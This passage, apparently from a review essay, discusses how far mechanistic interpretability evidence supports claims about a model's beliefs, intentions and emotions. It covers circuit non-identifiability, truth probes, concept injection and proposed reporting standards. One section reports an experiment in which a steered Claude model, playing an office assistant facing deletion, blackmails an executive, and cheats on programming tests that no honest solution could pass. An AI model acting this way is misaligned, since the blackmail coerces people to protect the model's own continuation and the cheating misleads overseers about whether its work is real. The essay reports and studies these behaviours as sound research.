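They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that matched either one. To test a match, they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total, so even a perfect score on an intervention test did not determine which algorithm the network used.

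As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. A circuit with one unnecessary neuron counts separately from the same circuit without it, and an algorithm found in two places counts twice. Language models also differ greatly from networks of six hidden neurons, although Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits. They add that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. That is reasonable as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions, but in the two-route network their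 predictions differ as soon as one route fails.

The problem gets worse when researchers allow more complex translations between activations and an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. Researchers usually allow only linear translations, such as projection onto a direction, but the definition doesn't require linearity.

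Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on how complex the translation from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables can be, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. The activation then identifies the input, so a flexible enough translation can itself compute whatever the algorithm would have computed, and that computation is wrongly attributed to the network.

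In their experiments, such translations reached 100% accuracy on the "Mary and John" task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Accuracy here is the share of interventions whose result matches the algorithm's prediction. Hewitt and Liang's control task revealed a similar problem with large probes, but this result is more surprising because the test involves interventions.

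Allowing only linear translations avoids the problem but could miss information that a model stores in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow. They found, however, that trained models needed simpler translations than untrained ones, and that the required complexity fell during training. Reporting the simplest translation that works, for both the trained model and an untrained one, would therefore be more informative than reporting accuracy alone.

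### Two accounts of group multiplication

Lan and colleagues open their paper with a dispute of this kind. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Researchers had trained small networks to predict the result of combining two operations, then tried to work out how the networks did it.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks trained on group operations represent each operation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) explained the same networks using cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of operations within a group. Both papers passed peer review, though their conclusions contradicted each other. According to Lan and colleagues, a third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), reconciled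 the two accounts. Each was partly correct, but their results could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

Both accounts could fit the same neuron. A rearrangement of five objects can be written as a 5×5 matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j if object j moves to position i, and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The 24 rearrangements that move object 2 to position 4 all have a 1 in row 4, column 2, and they also form a coset. A neuron that is active for exactly those 24 could be holding that matrix entry or detecting the coset, and recording its activity can't distinguish the two. Distinguishing them would require an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results, such as one on how later layers combine that neuron with others.

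### Modular addition, from pattern to mechanism

The best-understood case is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to add numbers the way a clock does. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The network receives a and b and predicts the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that it does this by rotation. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two points using standard identities:

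cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Each possible answer c gets a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, the number 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2.

One frequency barely separates neighbouring answers. With modulus p = 101 and frequency k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. Adding a second frequency, k = 30, brings the right answer's total to 2 and the next number's to 0.71. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that the trained networks used between three and eight frequencies.

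On their own, the waves in the embeddings would have supported only a claim about decodability. Nanda and colleagues also checked that the weights and activations matched the trigonometric calculation, and they ablated individual frequencies, which is a much more specific test than deleting a layer. If the account is right, removing a frequency that the network uses should damage its answers, and removing the others should not.

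The account also explained an oddity in the network's training, known as grokking. The network first memorised its training examples and much later, apparently suddenly, began to get new ones right. Measures based on the rotation algorithm showed that the jump came from two gradual changes. The algorithm grew stronger, and then the network removed its memorised answers.

*Case Studies* considers this claim validated within the scope of a toy model, because the researchers explained every weight matrix. The task made that possible because, with p = 101, there are only 10,201 pairs of inputs, so a researcher can test them all, and nobody disputes the right answers. In a study of lying, researchers can't test every input, and the right answer is open to dispute.

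Even here, the mechanism is not the only one that networks learn. Later work found that changing the training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. Researchers call the rotation algorithm the "clock" and one of its rivals the "pizza". The pizza algorithm also starts with points on a circle, but it averages them instead of adding their angles:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

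For 9 and 5, the midpoint is at 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, again the position of 2. For 11 and 3, the first factor is negative, so the midpoint is at 30° instead of 210°, but doubling it still gives 60°.

The clock and pizza algorithms both produce a circle in a plot of the embeddings, so the circle can't reveal which one a network uses. In the clock algorithm, the strength of the signal doesn't depend on a − b, but in the pizza algorithm it weakens as the points for a and b move apart. When the points are opposite, like 3 and 9 on a clock face, the pizza algorithm's signal vanishes at that circle's frequency. A researcher can therefore tell the algorithms apart by holding a + b fixed, varying a − b, and checking whether the network's confidence changes.

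An explanation of how one kind of network works may not apply to another. Earlier work had established that networks trained on modular addition learn Fourier features, but *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still had to work out how two-layer networks without attention use those features to compute an exact sum.

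## From an internal direction to a belief, an intention or a feeling

The rotation account of modular addition predicts the network's answers, and saying that the network "believes" 9 + 5 = 2 adds nothing. Researchers also use words like "believes" for language models, where they imply further predictions. If Ann believes that it is raining, she will probably take an umbrella, say yes when asked whether it is raining, and expect the washing on the line to be wet. But if she wants to get soaked, the same belief leads her to leave the umbrella at home. Calling a direction a belief therefore implies that it affects behaviour in many situations, in ways that depend on the model's goals. An experiment that steers one kind of answer tests only a little of this.

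### Reasoning backwards from a signal

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, argued that reverse inference, the step from an active brain region back to a mental process, is not deductively valid but can still provide some information. Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / P(signal)

Suppose a direction is active in 90% of the cases where a model is in some state and in 30% of other cases, and the model is in that state 10% of the time. Of 1,000 cases, 100 involve the state, and the direction is active in 90 of them. It is also active in 270 of the other 900. The state is therefore present in 90 of the 360 cases where the direction is active. Observing that the direction is active raises the probability of the state from 10% to 25%, but the state is still more likely to be absent than present.

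Making the signal more sensitive would barely help. Even if it appeared in every case with the state, the posterior would rise only to 27%. Reducing its rate in the other cases from 30% to 3% would raise the posterior to 77%. Poldrack estimated such quantities from a database of brain-imaging studies and also concluded that poor selectivity particularly limits reverse inference.

All three inputs are harder to estimate for a language model. The 30% false positive rate depends on which other cases the researcher includes, such as fiction or sarcasm. Estimating the 90% true positive rate requires cases where the model is known to be in the state, which is the labelling problem that lie detectors face. The 10% prior applies only if the model can be in the state at all. For someone who gives that a 50% chance, the prior falls to 5%, and the same signal raises the probability to only 14%.

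In a companion paper, Henson (2006) described "forward inference", which uses qualitatively different patterns of brain activity to decide between theories. Suppose one theory is that a model lies and role-plays by the same process, and another is that it uses a different process for each. If well-matched prompts produced qualitatively different activations for lying and role-play, that would support the second theory. The researcher would not have to decide whether either process should be called an "intention".

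### Four conditions for a belief

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann argued in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that two well-known kinds of probe had not found beliefs. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B and trained them on labelled statements with almost no negations. When they tested the probes on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of the six did worse than guessing. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data did not help much.

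Training on more negated statements would probably produce a better probe, as Levinstein and Herrmann accept. But researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe that had learned "true and commonly believed" would pass the same tests. It would fail on disputed claims, where people would most like to know what the model believes.

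The second kind of probe, from Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. The researcher trains it to give a statement x and its negation scores that add up to 1, with one close to 0:

loss = (p(x) + p(not x) − 1)² + min(p(x), p(not x))²

A probe can reduce this loss to 0 by assigning 1 to every plain sentence and 0 to every negated one, but it would then classify only about half of the sentences correctly. Burns and colleagues rescaled the activations to hide the negation from the probe. When Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, their non-linear probes still detected the negation at two of three layers. The probes' accuracy in classifying the sentences as true or false was between 50% and 57%.

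This kind of coherence can't single out truth. For any property q, the probability that x is true and has q and the probability that x is false or lacks q sum to 1, so "true and commonly believed" passes the test as well as "true" does.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, then proposed four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. Each is a matter of degree:

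- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Otherwise they can't help to explain its success.
- Coherence: rewording a sentence doesn't change the belief, and the method also works on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same decoding method works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
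- Use: the model draws on the representation, in the way one draws on a belief, when it works out what to write.

They illustrate use with a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If the researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should switch to the newspaper. Use is difficult to test more widely because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but they would write very different things.

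Uniformity is the condition most open to dispute, because it is partly for the researcher's benefit. A model could track truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but it would lack a single representation of them. They cite weak evidence that this happens from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

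Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether beliefs should also be stable over time. People generally keep a belief until they learn something relevant, and it may be reasonable to expect the same of a model within one conversation.

### A truth probe in a longer conversation

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, followed a probe's score through a conversation. Tran asked open models short factual questions and averaged the last-layer activations over the tokens of each answer. A linear probe learned to predict from these activations whether the first answer was correct. Tran then froze the probe and applied it to the model's later answers:

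s = σ(v · h)

Here v holds the probe's weights, h is the standardised activation for the current answer, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Between answers, the user asked again, agreed, objected, or supplied a right or wrong answer. If the score measured truth, it should rise when the model's answer changes from wrong to right, fall when the answer changes from right to wrong, and otherwise stay about the same.

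Qwen2.5-7B got 119 of 200 trivia questions right. When the user asked it to answer again without giving it any evidence about the answer, all 81 wrong answers stayed wrong, but their average score rose by 0.38. The score rose by 0.64 when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one that the user supplied, and fell by about 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a right answer.

Much of that first rise could be an artefact of overfitting. The probe separated right and wrong first answers perfectly, so the wrong ones started with scores near 0, where almost any change would be an increase. That may be why the rise appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset when Tran tested probes on the questions used to train them.

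Tran also tested probes on questions they had never seen, which removes this problem. The score then rose by 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B, with a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.39, and none of the probes trained on shuffled labels matched it. The score rose by 0.20 in Llama-3-8B. In Qwen2-7B, the interval included zero. The score fell in Mistral and Phi-4, and in Qwen2.5-14B it fell after a repeated question but rose after agreement. The finding is also exploratory. Tran had preregistered two other hypotheses, but one failed and the other was inconclusive.

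Tran calls the score a "persistence readout" because, in Qwen2.5-7B, it rose when the model kept its answer. The name is not quite accurate, since the largest rise came when the model changed its answer. Tran makes no psychological or causal claim about the score.

For that one model, the result is good evidence that the score does not measure truth. It is weaker evidence that the score does not measure belief, because a person who repeats a wrong answer may become surer of it, and a model might too. Such a belief would lack the stability that Herrmann and Levinstein discuss. The probe was fairly accurate at first, which is another of their conditions, but its AUROC on unseen questions fell from 0.85 to 0.65 after the user argued for wrong answers. Tran did not test their uniformity condition, because each dataset had its own probe, or their use condition, because the study included no steering.

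Tran compared the probe with three other measures of confidence. After the repeated question, the confidence that Qwen2.5-7B stated in words fell by 0.10. The likelihood it assigned to its answer rose by 0.14, and the probability it gave to the answer being true barely moved. Tran concludes that these can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence. That goes a little too far, because several biased measures can respond to the same quantity. But researchers can't substitute one measure for another.

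The model's behaviour was no steadier. When the user simply stated a wrong answer, the model changed 77 of its 119 right answers to wrong ones. It may have changed its mind, or it may have gone along with the user without changing what it would count as true. Accuracy alone can't show which happened.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Tran had to infer the model's state from its activations. In concept injection, the researcher puts a known pattern into the activations and checks whether the model reports it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model responded to a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for that word. Lindsey told the model that researchers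 might inject a thought into it, asked whether it noticed one and what it was about, and added the word's vector to the activations.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it named the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Without an injection, the publicly released models made no false reports in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-report rate of up to about 3%.

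Lindsey also tested some less interesting explanations:

- The vectors might make the model say yes to anything. Injecting them during unrelated questions whose answer was no did not produce more yeses.
- Any disturbance might work. Random vectors had to be as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength before the model noticed any of them, and it then did so on only 9 of 100 trials.
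- The model might claim to notice a thought just to have a reason to mention the word. When Lindsey let it name a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing, it still reported an injection on 18% of trials.

For Lindsey, introspective awareness requires that a model's description of its internal state is accurate and causally depends on that state. The state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent internally *that* it is in the state, rather than just being more likely to say a word such as "bread". Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last condition. The paper claims "some functional awareness" of internal states, which it describes as highly unreliable, but does not claim that the rest of a model's report is accurate. In some examples, the model described an emotional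 reaction to the injection, which the experiment could not verify.

In another experiment, on intention, Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word did not have a similar effect, so the model was evidently using its earlier activations to answer. The experiment shows how a model comes to call an output intended, but it does not show that an intention produced the output, because the model had never chosen the word.

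### Why the thought was so often an apple

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. After garbled responses were excluded, Qwen reported an injection on 54% of trials at the best layer and Llama on 32%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 and 50 such trials. Both models were much worse at naming the concept, with accuracy no higher than 14% at any layer.

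When the models named the wrong concept, their most common guess was "apple", which made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. A model that could partly identify the injected concept should make related mistakes, such as "river" for "lake", but the wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words regardless of which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The correct guesses would then come from steering, which makes a model more likely to mention the injected concept whether or not it has identified it.

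Two further experiments support this explanation. Putting the concept's name into Qwen's earlier reply raised its rate of correct naming by up to 18 percentage points and its detection rate by at most 11. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its response, correct naming dropped sharply. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had reported evidence that models detect the content, but Lederman and Mahowald object that the study's design doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being steered towards it.

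At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself, which suggests a bias towards yes on this kind of prompt. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where this bias was low. Even there, in one setting, an injected Qwen said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about the real injections, so they still think that the models detect something.

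They compare their result to Nisbett and Wilson's influential 1977 theory of human introspection, according to which people make up the content of many of their self-reports. Someone could accept that these models introspect in this sense and still have no reason to trust a model's report of which belief or feeling it has.

### Desperation, calm and blackmail

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. To reduce the influence of other features, they also removed the main directions of variation in a set of neutral conversations.

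The resulting vectors responded to more than emotional words. When the researchers changed only the number in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", the scores changed with the danger of the dose.

The researchers also asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Activities that produced higher scores on the "blissful" vector tended to have higher ratings (r = 0.71). Adding that vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough for the model to choose it about 77% of the time over one it had previously rated equal. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the more positively a vector's scores correlated with the ratings, the more adding that vector tended to raise them (r = 0.85).

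In another test, the model played an office assistant that faced deletion and could blackmail the responsible executive over an affair. It chose blackmail on 72% of trials when the researchers steered it towards "desperate", and on none when they steered it towards "calm". Steering with the same vectors also changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The rate rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. Some of the cheating responses contained no visible sign of emotion.

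Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that are modelled on how people act when experiencing an emotion and are driven by internal representations of that emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything. The vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, and they tend to track the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood.

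A sceptic could therefore say that steering makes the model write a desperate character, and that desperate characters in stories resort to blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues largely agree, but they object to calling this "just" character simulation. The assistant is itself a character that the model plays, so a representation that changes the character changes what the assistant does.

### Are the mental words earned?

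Herrmann and Levinstein judge talk of beliefs partly by its usefulness. They say that if a representation meets their conditions, calling it a belief helps people predict and explain what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues defend "functional emotions" in a similar way. The neuroscientists at Stanford's Luo Lab suggest the emotion experiments make "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" useful for language models, though they say it is debatable whether the results can teach us about brains.

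The older sceptical argument is that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. In passages that Levinstein and Herrmann quote, Bender and colleagues describe such a model as stitching words together "without any reference to meaning", and Shanahan compares its knowledge to an encyclopaedia's. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how it reaches that goal. An investor may care only about profit, but accurate beliefs about companies help the investor make money, and tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text. This reply answers the sceptical argument, but it doesn't show that models have beliefs.

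A harder objection is that mental words carry untested assumptions. "Desperate" normally describes one person, who stays desperate for a while and feels something. The emotion vectors are not tied to a single character, their activation changes quickly, and the experiments did not address feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues answer that a model can attend to earlier text whenever it needs to, so it may not need a lasting internal state. That is plausible, but if it is true, a high score at one token is poor evidence that the model was desperate throughout a conversation.

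Calling an internal direction "functional" doesn't settle whether it amounts to a belief, an intention or a feeling, because researchers use the word for very different amounts of evidence. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) counts an emotion vector as functional if adding it changes behaviour, so a vector that merely disrupted the model would qualify. The same paper describes theories on which emotions direct attention, manage competing goals and prepare a person to act. Evidence that a vector plays those roles would justify the word much better.

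We can judge a mental word partly by whether it predicts anything that a plainer description would miss. If we call a vector "a direction that increases blackmail", we would expect more steering to produce more blackmail. With the "angry" vector, blackmail rose at first and then fell, because under stronger steering the assistant told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its leverage. An angry person might behave this way, but the researchers explained the result after reading the transcripts, and they found some other effects unexpected, such as "happy" and "sad" both reducing blackmail. Emotion words can fit many outcomes, so predictions made before the steering would be more convincing.

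Williams and colleagues point out that believing the house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire, although both concern the same proposition. Similarly, a direction that represents blackmail could be part of a plan, a prediction or a worry, so finding it does not establish an intention. If the assistant intends to prevent its deletion, it should look for another method when the affair is missing from the emails and stop pursuing blackmail once the executive cancels the deletion. Researchers could test both predictions with and without steering.

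## Rules proposed for matching claims to evidence

Several groups have proposed rules to keep researchers from claiming more than their experiments support. Some rules call for extra experiments, some for a list of assumptions, and some only for more careful verbs. None has become standard. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues offered their criteria only as a starting point, because the thresholds for success may be arbitrary and testing every criterion could take too many resources in large studies.

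To compare the proposals, suppose the researcher from the lying experiment submits the violin plot under its original title, "The model knows when it is lying".

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that people often group together as "fragility":

- Estimation error: the result would change with another random seed, dataset or setting, or the researcher did not correct for multiple tests.
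- Poor fit: even the best explanation of the permitted kind describes the model badly. If no single direction tracks lying, the best direction will still miss many lies.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, the researcher measures whether a probe can decode a concept and reports that the model computes it.

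More data from the same prompts can reduce estimation error, but it cannot fix a mismatch between the claim and the evidence. For example, a violin plot of a million false statements would not show whether the model intended to deceive.

Confidence intervals often understate estimation error because they cover only the choice of prompts. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven other choices in the search for GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a claim about the circuit, and 73.2% of pairs of these combinations led to different claims. Much of the disagreement concerned the circuit's size. When Mahale held size fixed and left it out of the claim, the share of differing pairs fell to 27.1%. But the circuits had a median overlap of only 4%, equivalent to two 26-part circuits sharing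 two parts.

The Dead Salmons paper asks authors to specify which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. Then

expected error = average over the questions of D(correct answer, explanation's answer)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. For the lie probe, each question is whether an activation came from a lie, the permitted explanations are linear probes, and D is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error is then 1 minus the probe's accuracy. But the title "The model knows when it is lying" raises other questions, such as whether the chatbot would still lie without the direction. The probe can't answer those, however accurate it is.

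The authors would then report the remaining error, any other explanations that do equally well, and the uncertainty across seeds and analysis choices. They would also compare the result with null models and state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. They could still choose questions that suit an explanation they favour, but readers would see which questions they chose. Asking fewer questions would not make an explanation unique, because any explanation that answers the full set perfectly also answers every subset perfectly.

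### Listing the assumptions

Economists who claim that a training scheme raised wages have to explain why the people who took it are comparable to those who did not. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want a similar norm for interpretability. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch does not switch on a normally inactive pathway. Makelov and colleagues' three-number network broke that assumption, and the patch still changed the output perfectly. Lin and Liu would require authors to:

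1. state in the abstract whether they claim a cause or only an association;
2. name the strategy that identifies the cause, if they claim one;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the results change if it fails, or state what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false.

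Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits. In the first, one coder examined ten papers that Lin and Liu had picked to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers used a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as causal support without separately stating the assumptions behind it. Three more did so in part.

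For the second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. They found no dedicated section in any of them, and they found that a validation score replaced the assumptions in 19 or 26 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed on 77% of papers about this replacement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.43:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

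Chance alone would have produced about 60% agreement, so the coders closed less than half of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

Lin and Liu treat their finding that none of the 30 papers had a section on assumptions as their most robust, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. Better evidence comes from the ten-paper audit, which also found none. Even if those ten papers were a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all papers having one. The case for disclosing assumptions doesn't depend on these counts, because a causal conclusion needs its assumptions regardless of how many papers state them.

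The protocol has a bigger gap for claims about minds, because it applies only when authors use causal vocabulary, and "knows" is not obviously a causal word. The researcher could satisfy the protocol by saying that the violin plot shows an association, and still keep the title.

### Matching the verb to the experiment

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, start from a hierarchy of questions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. They illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

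- Association: do certain activations predict refusal? If P(refusal | activation) differs from P(refusal), the author can write that refusal is decodable from that layer.
- Intervention: does changing the activation change how often the model refuses? The author compares P(refusal | do(activation = h)) with the ordinary rate, where "do" means that the researcher sets the value. A difference supports a claim about the tested conditions, but it doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new attacks.
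- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt where the model complied, what change to the activation would have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher level. To see how often authors claim more than their evidence supports, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 186 claims from 50 papers, with human oversight. The model compared the level of each claim's method with the level of its wording. "Predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5% of the 185 claims that could be scored (95% interval about 44% to 63%).

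That figure depends heavily on who does the classifying. When seven language models repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues say they measured the risk that readers will misunderstand, not the share of results that are wrong. They also acknowledge that many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from". Under their own coding rules, "encodes" is a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. An author can avoid the ambiguity by writing that a probe predicted Y from X.

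A researcher can answer a counterfactual question, the top level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, by rerunning the same prompt with the change in place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that experiments on networks are perfectly reproducible and that researchers can intervene at any point. The researcher still has to decide whether to hold later layers fixed.

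However, reaching the top level does not establish a mental state. The ten-line program prints a false capital when its "lie" setting is on. The counterfactual claim that it would have printed "Canberra" with the setting off is true, even though the program has no intentions.

### Grades and continuous review

The website Mechanistic Validity offers a grading system for claims about circuits. In *Verdicts*, it sets out five tiers, each of which adds to the requirements of the one before:

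| Tier | Main evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, falsifiable claim and at least one measurement | A probe result |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the component changes the behaviour more than disrupting random components of the same size | The name-completion circuit |
| Mechanistically supported | The component is also sufficient, its effect is specific, and the result replicates | A circuit that passes all three tests on one task |
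| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result extends to new prompts or model sizes | Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in a text |
| Validated (within scope) | Every component has a known function, and a new numerical prediction has come true | Modular addition |

Two other verdicts fall outside the scale. "Underdetermined" means that the evidence fits rival accounts about equally well, and "disconfirmed" means that it contradicts the claim. The weakest kind of evidence sets the tier, so a claim supported by a causal experiment with an unreliable measurement stays at "Proposed". Each verdict also includes the strongest and weakest evidence, the claim's scope and the next experiment needed.

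The violin plot would be graded "Proposed" at best. The site's *Design Principles* add that authors don't need to overstate an intermediate verdict to make a finding publishable. The grades also apply to labels. *Case Studies* criticises researchers for calling a decodable board position in a game-playing model a "world model".

Assigning a tier still requires judgement. *Verdicts* gives two circuits as examples of "mechanistically supported", one that compares years and one that suppresses copied words, but *Case Studies*, a page from the same project, places both a tier lower. Reviewers can differ in the same way, but the verdict format at least makes it possible to see which piece of evidence they disagree about.

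Lan and colleagues focus on what happens after publication. They propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and objections at any time, then turn recurring lessons into guidelines that remain open to revision. Software would trace each claim to the plots and assumptions behind it and alert readers if one of those assumptions failed. As an example of a useful comment, they cite a forum post in which a researcher retested the name-completion circuit with a different method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, a result that someone who read only the paper would have missed.

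This would require authors to share enough for others to rerun the work, including the exact model, prompts, seeds and code. Lan and colleagues imagine an audit of a medical model in which the results replicate but the metric is wrong. The study measures only the probability of the label "urgent". Suppose the model gives logits of 2 to "urgent", 2 to "not urgent" and 3 to "unclear". The probability of "urgent" is

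e² / (e² + e² + e³) ≈ 21%

If a patch lowers the logit for "unclear" to 0, the probability of "urgent" rises to 47%, although the model still has no preference between "urgent" and "not urgent". Replicating the study would only repeat the mistake of reading that rise as a preference for "urgent".

Of these proposals, Lan and colleagues' guidelines come closest to addressing the word "knows". They advise researchers to prefer describing operations and causes to telling human-like stories. But the platform depends on a community of reviewers that does not exist yet.

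### The case for looking before measuring

*Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) argues that interpretability is too young to rely on standard measurements. A statistic can help researchers choose between known hypotheses, but they don't yet know which hypotheses to consider. For example, a nineteenth-century physicist who listed explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. The essay compares some interpretability research to "Cargo-Cult Science" because researchers define a metric and measure it carefully, but never establish that it tracks the property they care about.

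Their example comes from their own team at Anthropic. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to use few features at a time, usually by adding a penalty proportional to each feature's activity. This L1 penalty also makes active features weaker than they should be. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) describes an attempt to fix this with a penalty that levels off:

penalty = (A/B) × tanh(Bx)

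Here x is the feature's activity, and A and B are settings. With both set to 1, raising x from 0 to 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the penalty, but raising it from 5 to 5.1 adds almost nothing. The penalty therefore does little to shrink strong features.

By the usual measures, the new method offered a better trade-off between using few features and preserving the language model's performance, often by a wide margin. But the researchers found its features much harder to interpret when they inspected them. Many more features were active very often, some on over 10% of the data.

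This example supports the essay's warning, but it also shows that numbers are useful. The researchers found the problem by reading features, then explained it by counting how often each feature was active. In August 2024, Anthropic described evaluations that measure how interpretable features are. This follows the order Olah and Jermyn recommend, looking first and then building a metric from what you find. The problem they see in bad metrics is also the fourth failure in the Dead Salmons paper, a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim.

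The two sides differ more over what can replace a statistical test. Olah and Jermyn propose the "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise or an artefact. For example, Robert Hooke needed no p-value when he saw cells through a microscope, and he would not have needed one even if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting samples first.

In interpretability, however, detailed structure can come from sources other than the model's training. Random walks produce smooth parabolas in PCA plots, and random networks yield features that people can describe. Olah and Jermyn anticipate this objection with the example of image explanations that look structured mainly because the original image is, and they concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research". Running the same analysis on a random network directly checks for one such source. The violin plot needs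 a further check because its structure could come from the prompts.

### Exploration, checklists and usefulness

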